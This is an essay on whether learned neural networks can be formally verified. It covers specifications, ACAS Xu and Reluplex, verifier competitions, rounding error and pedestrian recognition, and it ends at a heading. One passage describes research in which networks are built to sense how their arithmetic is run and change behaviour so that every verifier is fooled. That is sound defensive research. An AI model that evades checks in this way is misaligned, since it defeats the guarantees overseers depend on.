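# Whether tasks that can be learned but not specified limit what can be verified

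## The argument that what cannot be specified cannot be verified

Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what a program will do. An engineer writes down what the program must achieve, precisely enough for a machine to check, and then proves that it does so on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the practice to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input.

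In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. This suits tasks such as translation or recognising faces, which people do easily but cannot reduce to instructions. But if people use machine learning because they cannot write down what a correct answer is, and every proof needs a written statement to prove, then it would seem that learned programs cannot be verified at all. Such programs are already used in cars, hospitals and malware detectors, so it matters in practice whether this argument is sound.

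### Specifications, proofs and learned functions

A *specification* is a written statement of which outputs are acceptable for each input. It can be expressed as a relation R(x, y), which holds when y is an acceptable output for x. The relation may accept several outputs for one input, and it need not show how to find any of them. Program synthesis is the automatic production of a program from examples, a score or a specification. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) builds on the separation between stating what is acceptable and finding it, and uses specifications of the form "find z such that R(a, z)". For the whole-number square root of n, the relation is z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². When n = 10, the answer 3 passes because 9 ≤ 10 < 16, and 4 fails, but the formula gives no procedure for finding 3.

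*Verification* of a function f then means proving that

R(x, f(x)) holds for every x in X,

where X is a stated range of inputs. *Testing* means trying f on a sample from X. It does not matter who or what produced the proof, because a *proof checker*, a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof, can inspect it afterwards. For neural networks, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, express the same problem as a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. A verification tool looks for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P and produces an output that violates Q, or else concludes that none exists.

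A *learned solution* is a function, usually a neural network, that training selects from a large family because it performs well in training. Given examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the training procedure searches for weights that make the average mismatch between f(xᵢ) and yᵢ small. If there is a reward instead of examples, it searches for weights that earn a high reward. Either way, training uses finitely many cases, and the network's behaviour on other inputs depends on how it generalises. Any accuracy measured afterwards holds for a particular *input distribution* (the probabilities with which different inputs occur) and may not hold for inputs from a different camera or country.

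There is also a middle ground. A *partial specification* demands some property of the outputs without settling the correct one for every input. The best-studied example is *local robustness*, the property that small changes to a given input c do not change the network's answer. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as follows, with small constants ε and δ:

for every x, if ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ δ.

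The formula does not require the answer at c to be correct. A network that confidently classifies a photograph of a pedestrian as a lamp post, and still does so when the light changes slightly, satisfies the formula.

### The argument in steps

With these definitions the case against verifying learned solutions takes five lines.

1. People use machine learning for a task when they cannot write down which outputs are correct.
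2. For such a task, therefore, nobody has a specification R.
3. To verify a function is to prove that it satisfies a specification on every input in a stated range.
4. Without R there is no statement to prove.
5. Nobody can therefore verify a learned solution to such a task.

Practitioners have voiced the opening premise for years. In 2016 Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Missing From Machine Learning* quoted Bill Neifert of the chip designer ARM: "If you could see all of the eventualities, you wouldn't need machine learning." Albarghouthi argues that Turing could prove his factorial routine correct because mathematics already defines the factorial. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi, and Albarghouthi gives this as the reason for using deep learning. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) go further in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*,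 arguing that writing a proper specification over raw inputs such as pixels is no easier than programming a solution to the task by hand.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the traditional view as holding that people deploy machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other. This claim is weaker than the opening premise because, as the square-root formula shows, one can have a complete definition without an algorithm. Line 2 therefore does not follow from the lack of an algorithm alone.

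Line 4 also has a gap, since a partial specification is a statement that one can prove too. However, the argument's defenders could add that the range X is usually undefined, as well as R. A network only has to behave well on inputs it will actually meet, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs. The usual substitute for X is a set of small regions around the training examples.

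### The dog picture, and a network as its own specification

The argument came up in a dispute about AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that powerful AI systems should run only if they carry a machine-checkable proof that they meet requirements written by people. In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter objected that even the supposedly simple requirements, such as refusing to help terrorists spread a virus, are far beyond what anyone can express as a formal condition on a program's inputs and outputs. As a much simpler example, the commenter gave the task of defining a function that takes the roughly three million numbers in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel colour picture and returns the true probability that the picture contains what you would call a dog.

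Nobody knows how to write this function. The commenter thinks the closest anyone can come is to train a network on dog pictures and accept the function it computes as the best formal specification available. Written out as mathematics, that function would fill thousands of pages that no one could follow.

A trained network cannot usefully serve as its own specification. Let R(x, y) mean "y = f(x)", where f is the trained network. The statement to prove, that R(x, f(x)) holds for every x, then becomes f(x) = f(x). This is true of any network measured against its own outputs, including the same network before training or one that answers "dog" to every picture. If the network labels a wolf as a dog, "dog" is the correct answer under this definition, so the proof rules out no errors.

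Some similar practices do produce informative proofs. One can prove that a smaller, faster network g gives the same answers as f on some range of pictures; Albarghouthi lists this kind of equivalence among the properties worth verifying. The proof is informative because it could fail, though g inherits every mistake that f makes. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network as part of the specification. To require that a car brakes at stop signs, one trains a separate recogniser of stop signs, preferably on different data, and proves that the driving network brakes whenever the recogniser reports a sign, though the recogniser itself may be wrong.

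Geng and colleagues work within a single network. For each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, they look for a pattern of neurons that are on or off for nearly all training images of that digit, then prove that any input producing the pattern receives that digit's label. These verified patterns cover up to 84% of unseen test images, while proofs that rely on small neighbourhoods around training images cover none. But the proof only relates the network's internal activity to its output. The evidence that either one matches the actual digit comes only from counting images. In one version, 967 of the 980 test images of a zero produced the pattern for zero, and so did 20 images of other digits. Requiring a more specific pattern reduced the images of other digits to one, but also reduced the zeros to 775.

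### Three things that may be missing

"We cannot specify it" can mean that there is no relation R, no *answer check* (a procedure that judges a proposed answer without giving a way to find it), or no method that someone could state and follow. A task can lack one of these and still have another.

| Task | Written relation R | Answer check | Statable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling whether a card number has a valid checksum | Yes, an arithmetic rule on the digits | Yes, repeat the sum | Yes, the same sum |
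| Choosing a chess move | Yes: no other move gives a better result under best play | For a finished game, yes; for a single move, usually too costly | Exhaustive search, in principle; far too long to run |
| Recognising a dog in a picture | No | Yes, a person looks | No |
| Telling a patient's sex from a retinal photograph | Not in terms of the image | Yes, the patient's record | None that eye doctors knew |

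An answer check is enough for training and testing. It is enough for verification only when someone has written it as a program or formula, which makes it a specification. A person can judge many dog pictures by eye, but nobody can reason from those judgments to all possible pictures. The distinction matters partly because people use "verify" in different senses. Karpathy says in *Verifiability* that hand-written software easily automates what people can specify, and learned software easily automates what they can verify. He means tasks that a system can attempt many times, with an automatic reward for each attempt, which requires an answer check but no proof.

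For other tasks, R exists but is defined by reference to the world outside the image. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) trained a network to estimate a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a road. They had no formula for the right answer in terms of pixels, but they could use ordinary geometry to compute the picture from a given offset and angle. They therefore defined a correct answer as the offset and angle of a camera that could have taken the picture, which is a complete specification for their idealised scene.

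Their proof divides the camera positions of interest into small tiles. For each tile, it computes the range of true values and a set containing every picture that a camera in the tile could take, then bounds the network's output over that set. If the true value lies between l and u and the output between l′ and u′, the error cannot exceed the larger of u′ − l and u − l′. The largest of these bounds across all tiles limits the error for every picture that the scene can produce, a guarantee that robustness alone cannot provide.

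The commenter who discussed dogs suggested that a similar approach might work for simple objects, which one could specify as three-dimensional shapes and project onto an image, but doubted that it would help with dogs. Only two quantities vary in the road scene, while images of dogs vary in breed, posture, fur, lighting and the objects hiding part of the dog, and nobody has a model that generates all dogs and only dogs.

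### Three versions of the ceiling

People who conclude that there is a *ceiling* on how much anyone can verify about a learned solution do not all mean the same limit.

The *total ceiling* is the claim that nothing about a learned solution can be verified. It needs line 4 to hold with no allowance for partial specifications, and Albarghouthi rejects it outright because people who cannot say everything a network should do can often still describe some things it should or should not do. A separate argument for the same conclusion uses computability theory. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, explains this argument by Alfonseca and colleagues. Suppose a procedure could decide, for any program, whether it ever does something unsafe. For any other program, one could write a new program that runs it and then does the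 unsafe thing. Applying the procedure to the new program would show whether the original halts, but no procedure can decide that for every program. The result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. The networks in Albarghouthi's book also contain no open-ended loops, so they always halt.

The *specification ceiling* is the claim that people can verify only the properties they can state. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) holds that verifiable computing for machine learning will necessarily remain restricted to what humans can specify. The claim is close to a truism given the definition of verification, and how much it limits verification in practice depends on how much people manage to state, which so far has been rather little. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that research on verifying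 learned models has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, above all local robustness.

Some work tries to widen the range of what can be specified. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys methods that learn a specification from examples of desired and undesired behaviour and express it in a temporal logic that a trained person can read. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still calls specification a persistent bottleneck, and suggests having large AI models propose requirements, which consistency checks and human review then confirm or reject. Both approaches use learning to help write the specification R. A proof against a learned R is only as good as the reasons for thinking that R captures what people wanted, so it matters that R is *human-legible*, meaning that a trained person can understand it, apply it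 and argue about it.

According to the *cost ceiling* argument, the statement and its proof both exist, but finding the proof takes more work than anyone can do. Yang and Rinard's tiles illustrate the problem. With a hundred steps for each varying quantity, two quantities require ten thousand tiles and ten would require 10²⁰. Opinions differ on whether this is what limits verification in practice. Albarghouthi counts himself among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification, because asking the right questions is the hard part.

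### The reply: learn with networks, run something else

Tegmark and Omohundro accept much of the pessimism. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy for easy formal verification, and they do not propose to verify them. They argue that this is unnecessary because networks are useful for learning but are not needed once learning is over.

Neural networks learn well because their output varies smoothly with their weights, so a training procedure can repeatedly find small adjustments that reduce the error. A search through all possible Python programs has no such slope to follow and must cope with exponentially many candidates. The network's advantage applies only during training. In Tegmark and Omohundro's words, "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." A trained network is just one way to carry out a computation, and they expect ordinary software to do the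 same work about as efficiently.

Tegmark and Omohundro therefore divide the work into four steps. AI systems discover the knowledge and algorithms; people, with AI assistance, write the specification; AI systems write code to meet it; and AI systems prove that the code does. People don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because they can check it with a short program, which for one widely used proof language takes only about 300 lines of Python. The knowledge has to come out of the network by *extraction*, which means turning what a trained network has learned into a program, formula, concept or rule outside it. A system might write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down how objects fall, or a second AI system might examine the first one's weights and recover the algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a difficulty with having a system describe its own knowledge. Humans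 are the only species that does this fairly well, so a machine may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can, and some researchers think that would be too late for safety.

In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark turned this difficulty into a conjecture that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted should grow with its intelligence. He reasoned that cats cannot write code, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into code. He also reported that AI systems, given specifications written by people, produced code with a valid proof in 27% of cases in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Those figures measure success at writing code and proofs, not how much of a trained network's knowledge can be extracted, so the conjecture rests for now on the comparison between cats and people.

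The reply is strongest against the objection that large networks take too much work to verify, because readable, modular code should be easier to reason about than millions of weights. It helps less with the dog picture. Even if someone extracted a tidy program for recognising dogs, step two would still require a statement of what a dog looks like. Without one, there would be nothing to prove the program against, although people could at least read and criticise it. Tegmark and Omohundro leave the hard requirements for later and start with ones that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

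### Marr's Type 2 theories

The proposal also assumes that the network contains something more compact or better organised than the network itself. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, gave a reason to doubt that this is always true in *Artificial Intelligence* (1977). He separated the theory of a computation, meaning what it computes and why, from the algorithms that carry it out. The Fourier transform, for example, has a clean theory and several quite different algorithms. Marr said that a problem that divides in this way has a Type 1 theory. He used the term Type 2 for problems that may be solvable only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

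He suggested protein folding as an example. Many influences act on the chain as it folds, but only a few matter at any moment, and those few are decisive. If most of the influences are decisive at some stage, any simplified theory will go wrong somewhere, because it has to leave some of them out. He regarded the two types as ends of a spectrum.

If recognising a dog is a Type 2 problem, greater intelligence would not increase the extractable share in the way Tegmark expects. A very capable system could copy its knowledge into Python, but the copy would be about as long and complicated as the original. That would be a bigger obstacle to finding a legible method than to finding a proof, because even an irreducibly complicated process can have results that meet a short condition. Marr's distinction therefore concerns the third column of the table and does not settle the first.

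He also warned against elegant theories that are nearly right. The vision researcher Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart only when certain simple statistics of the images differ. The rule fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures with different statistics that people still cannot distinguish. A short rule drawn from a network could fail in the same way, matching the network's output on nearly every input anyone tries while describing a different process.

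Marr thought the main difficulty in artificial intelligence was that one can never be quite sure whether a problem has a Type 1 theory. Failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, because a problem solved by a large, clumsy program may also have a simple theory that nobody has yet formulated.

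## Networks for tasks with a written specification

People had written down the answers for aircraft collision avoidance before anyone trained a network to do it. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its designers computed the best advice for a large number of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers feared was too big for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. If verification fails here, a missing specification cannot be the reason, as it could be for the dog picture.

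### Checking the aircraft networks

Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and passes them through 300 hidden units in six layers. It then scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

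The table does not fully specify the networks, because it lists advice only at separate points, while a network also gives answers for every situation in between. Developers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of simulations can cover a continuous range. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. One is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, with both aircraft at high speed.

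A program called Reluplex then looked for a counterexample to each property. Six of the ten results were as follows.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the clear-of-conflict score stays at or below 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
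| With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous weak left, the advice is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | False | 11 hours |

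One of the two false properties was itself mistaken. The 35 networks that sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score were behaving acceptably, because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The failure after a previous "weak left" was a real fault in the network. Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

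Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. None requires that an aircraft avoid a collision as it repeatedly receives advice, follows it and moves. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined this loop and found that the network compression was unsafe. The earlier proofs remain correct, but they covered only a partial specification.

### How a verifier bounds an output

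Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function that engineers call a ReLU. A small example from Katz and colleagues has one input x, two such units and one output y:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Nobody can try every value of x, so a verifier passes the whole interval through the network.

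1. The first unit receives x, which lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. The second unit receives −x, which also lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1 too.
3. The network adds the two outputs, so y lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is true but too loose to prove the property. It allows both units to output 1 at once, which cannot happen because x would have to be both 1 and −1. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the interval. If x lies between 0 and 1, the second unit receives no positive input and outputs 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. If x lies between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y again lies between 0 and 1. These two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

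Each split fixes a unit as on or off. Once every unit is fixed, only linear arithmetic remains, which standard methods solve exactly. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits on the unit only after five repairs. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

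Today's leading tools also need fewer splits because they bound each unit with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers. In the example, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2 for every x between −1 and 1. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split.

### Worst cases and competition results

Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network meets a set of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

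The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or c", where each letter is 1 for true or 0 for false. For each clause one builds a unit that computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)),

which is 1 if at least one letter is true and 0 otherwise. The network's output adds up the clauses, so with n clauses it reaches n only if a single assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches n would solve every such puzzle quickly, and computer scientists have no fast method for that. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found gaps in the proof and repaired them. For instance, the original allowed a procedure to guess a real number without limiting how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show that the problem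 stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

This is a weaker obstacle than the halting problem, because splitting always eventually reaches the right answer for a ReLU network, and the theorem leaves open how long typical cases take. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures this by running verification tools on machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools.

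The ACAS Xu properties are now a routine benchmark with 186 problems. The three highest-ranked tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, each settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and refuting 47. The 186 include the five checks on which Reluplex ran out of time. Other problems in the competition also have written requirements. One network predicts how to run an electricity grid, and the properties limit how far its predictions may violate the physical constraints on power flow. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of those 69 problems.

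The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Yet no tool settled more than 38 of 60 problems about seven-layer image networks, a set that deliberately includes 18 on which α,β-CROWN had previously run out of time. The difficulty depends mainly on how many units can be either on or off across the range of inputs being checked, and a property about a few pixels may leave most units fixed on or off. The competition's networks are often made smaller for verification. Its vision transformers have only two or three layers. In a benchmark on medical advice and chatbot disclosure, the tools verify only a classifier with 128 hidden units, not the language model that produces the sentence vectors it takes as input.

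Verifiers are complicated programs and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. An unfinished entry had 955 of these cases, and the winner had one. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program could check.

### Rounding error

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that people run. Verifiers usually model networks with exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. The order of operations can therefore change the result. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the same terms in different orders, so a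 network can violate a property when it runs even if the property holds in exact arithmetic.

Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented a method for finding inputs on which a verifier's guarantee is false. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic used to run them and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested. Because the networks were designed to fool verifiers, the experiment does not estimate how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. It does mean that a proof that assumes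 exact arithmetic is not enough when someone may have tampered with the network. Szász and colleagues argue that accounting for the deployed arithmetic requires much more computation.

Rounding also makes it unclear whether some inputs are counterexamples. Since 2026 the competition has accepted a counterexample as definite only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. If the violation depends on a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's result that the property holds.

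### Networks written by a language model

One way to deal with rounding error is to build networks that do no rounding. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied 15 small networks built without training. They used a technique called weight-space programming, in which a language model read a plain-language description of each task and wrote a short Python program that sets every weight in the network. The tasks include finding the weekday of a date, checking completed Sudoku grids, detecting check in chess and validating card numbers.

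Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that 12 of the 15 networks are exact on every input in a stated range, and no proof took much more than a minute. One of the 12 first needed a correction because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every weekday wrong by one day. A thirteenth network computes US income tax to within $1.90. The other two perform tasks that have no exact answer, such as decoding a noisy signal.

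Most of the weights are small whole numbers or simple binary fractions. If a unit's weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms it adds never total more than 16,777,216, the 32-bit format stores every intermediate sum exactly, so the order of addition makes no difference. A proof in whole-number arithmetic then holds for the network as it runs. It would not hold in 16-bit arithmetic, where the network that finds shortest paths is wrong from the first step.

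The card-number network has too many possible inputs to test them all. There are 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits, and trying a million per second would take more than 300 years. Its specification is the Luhn checksum, which doubles every second digit of a 16-digit number, adds together the digits of any two-digit result (7 becomes 14 and then 5), and sums the 16 resulting digits. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

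The proof uses dynamic programming, processing the digits one at a time and merging partial strings with the same running total. After one digit there are 10 possible totals, from 0 to 9. After two digits there are 100 strings but only 19 possible totals, from 0 to 18. After all 16 digits there are 145 possible totals, from 0 to 144.

To show that the network also treats strings with the same total alike, the checking program records what each hidden unit has received so far and the remainder when the true total is divided by 10. It merges two partial strings only if all of these match, since the rest of the calculation must then be identical. At the end it had 145 distinct states, as many as there are possible totals. The network classified all of them correctly, so it is correct on all 10¹⁶ strings. The whole check took 0.11 seconds.

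The merging depends on how regular the weights are. In a trained network with irregular weights, two strings with the same total would usually send slightly different values to the hidden units, so the program could merge very few strings.

A proof can also show where a network stops working. The shortest-path network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but the proof shows that it is exact only for distances up to 4,096. On a chain of links of length 5, it should therefore first fail at link 820, and it did. Separately, Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered single weights in four of the networks. Random tests of 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 alterations that introduced errors, while the proof methods caught all 567.

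The language model also did well on 30 newly generated tasks, such as invented calendars and check-digit schemes. It produced 25 networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues could prove exact at the first attempt, and five tax networks that were off by at most 11 cents at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. But a network written from an outdated tax schedule would pass just as easily.

### What examples cannot teach

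Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same design on examples, and proved two theorems about what such training can miss. One concerns an input that is 0 in every training example. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it, so these examples never change the weights on this input, however many are collected. Under the usual training methods, those weights keep their random starting values, apart from shrinkage that does not depend on the data.

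One example is finding the weekday of a date. The network has separate inputs for the leading digits of the year, and some of these are never on if training covers only 1900 to 2099. Networks trained on those years got between 6.7% and 15.4% of dates in other centuries right, while guessing would get 14.3%. When the century was instead supplied as a single number, which is active throughout training, accuracy was at most 2.9%.

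The theorem also shows that a different learning method would not solve this. Suppose two tax schedules agree on every income in the training data, but their rates differ by r above some higher threshold K. Any learner receives the same examples from both schedules, so it makes the same predictions for both. At an income x above K, its expected error must be at least ½r(x − K) for one of them. If the rates differ by 10 percentage points, that is $50,000 at an income $1 million above the threshold.

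The other theorem concerns checksums like Luhn's. If the digits are random, knowing 15 of the 16 leaves the chance that the number is valid at exactly one in ten, because the remaining digit can still make the total end in any digit. A network that has learned how to treat only a few of the digits therefore predicts no better than one that has learned nothing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider a large family of checksums that double different sets of digits. They prove that training adjusts a network in almost the same way whichever checksum produced the labels, and that the difference shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer. This is consistent with the results for Luhn itself. Networks trained on more than 10 million examples scored between 49.3% and 51.0% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The theorem is about the family as a whole, so it does not prove that training must fail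 on Luhn's checksum in particular.

Claims about what training cannot find are easy to get wrong. The team had also claimed that training could not produce a network that checks Sudoku grids, but withdrew the claim when better-tuned training produced scores of 100% on every kind of grid they tested.

The Luhn checksum is the opposite of the dog picture, because anyone can write the rule in a few lines but training on examples did not find it. The network that computes it was not trained, so its proof shows only that being a neural network does not itself prevent verification, not that learned solutions are easy to verify. For trained networks, tools proved many properties in ACAS Xu and the competition but ran out of time on others that were stated just as precisely. Size and the computation required are therefore separate obstacles from a missing specification.

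## Recognising pedestrians without a definition of one

The ACAS Xu networks receive distance, angles and speeds as numbers from other instruments, so an engineer can write "an intruder 1,500 feet ahead" as a condition on the network's inputs. But a car that brakes for pedestrians relies on a camera, and none of the numbers in a picture represents a pedestrian or the distance to one. Engineers who want to prove something about such a car have mostly written specifications for the car's motion instead of for the picture.

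### Why the definition is missing

Verifying a pedestrian recogniser outright would require a relation R(x, y) that accepts the answer "pedestrian" for exactly those pictures x that show one. A first attempt might require an upright figure with two legs, but that would exclude a wheelchair user and a child standing behind a parked car, and include a shop mannequin and a life-size poster. Adding exceptions does not help much, because "leg" and "upright figure" would also need definitions in pixels, just as "dog" did.

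*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the car industry's main safety standard, suggests that tasks like recognising pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable". A vehicle that moves among people has to use human categories, and the paper cites psychological evidence that rules capture such categories only in part, so examples are needed as well. Rules can still provide a partial specification. The paper's example is that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which developers could use to discard false detections or to check a network after training. This rule would exclude some lamp posts, but not shorter objects such as dustbins. Applying it also requires knowing an object's height, which can't be worked out from a single picture without some other information about distance, because a tall object far away can look the same as a short one nearby.

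### Specifying the car instead of the network

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how one would specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They think a specification may be impossible to write for some tasks, and may also be unnecessary. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. A verifier then checks whether a system S, operating in an environment E, satisfies a property φ. In their example, φ requires the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This property refers to distances, not pixels, and applies equally to a pedestrian, a cow and another car.

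An automatic emergency brake shows how φ turns into a demand on the network. Suppose that a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), that its brakes reduce its speed by 6 m/s every second, and that they start to act half a second after the network reports an obstacle. To stop before a stationary object the car needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

The network must therefore report the object when it is at least 26.25 m away. If the network reports it at 20 m, the car has 12.5 m left when the brakes begin to act, and it hits the object at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

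Working backwards from φ has produced a partial specification for the network f:

if the camera takes picture x when an object is in the car's path, 26.25 to 30 m ahead, then f(x) = "obstacle".

The car covers those 3.75 m in a quarter of a second, during which a camera taking 30 pictures a second takes seven or eight. A single correct report would be enough to start the brakes, so the formula is stricter than φ requires. It is otherwise very permissive, since it allows the network to confuse a pedestrian with a dustbin and to report anything about people on the pavement.

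A network that reports an obstacle in every picture would satisfy the formula, but the car would never move, so developers must also require that the network reports no obstacle when the road is clear. Both requirements depend on what is actually on the road. A person, a laser scanner or a tape measure has to establish whether an object really was 26 m ahead, because nobody can calculate this from the picture with a formula. Yang and Rinard could compute every picture of their idealised road from two numbers, but nobody has a formula that generates every possible view of an object on a wet street at dusk. Developers can therefore test these requirements on labelled pictures, but they cannot prove that a network meets them for all pictures.

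The 26.25 m stopping distance also depends on the environment E. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, φ fails even with a perfect network, since the car would still be moving at about 14 m/s on impact. If rain halves the braking to 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 45 m. A proof of φ has to exclude such cases by assumption. Seshia and colleagues explain that E is hard to choose for a car in city traffic, where engineers may not even be able to list all the relevant variables. An environment model that allows for everything that might happen produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

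Seshia and colleagues propose that designers extract the assumptions under which φ holds and have the vehicle monitor them as it drives. In the braking example, a car that detected a loss of grip could slow to about 11 m/s, from which it would again stop within 26.25 m despite the weaker braking. Monitoring works less well for the assumption that nobody will step out from behind a van.

### What local robustness leaves out

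Much research on verifying image networks avoids the environment altogether and proves local robustness. For a network that sorts pictures into classes, the formula at a chosen picture c becomes:

for every x, if |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f(x) = f(c).

A wrong answer can satisfy this, as with the pedestrian labelled a lamp post. If the network answers "clear road" at c, a valid proof shows that it will miss the pedestrian in every picture in the neighbourhood of c.

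The neighbourhoods are also tiny compared with ordinary changes in a scene. Suppose ε is 2, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. In the thirtieth of a second between pictures, a car at 15 m/s moves half a metre, enough to shift a pedestrian's outline by a pixel or so. A pixel that showed a dark coat may now show pale tarmac and differ by 150. The new picture is then outside the neighbourhood, and the proof does not apply to it.

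Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that proofs about image networks do not cover the whole input space, and that nobody knows how to turn them into strong guarantees about the safety of a complete vehicle. Robustness is still worth proving against slight sensor noise or an attacker who can make only small changes. Checking robustness can also be useful during operation, since a system could take a second picture whenever the network's answer to the first is not robust.

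### An aircraft that steers by camera

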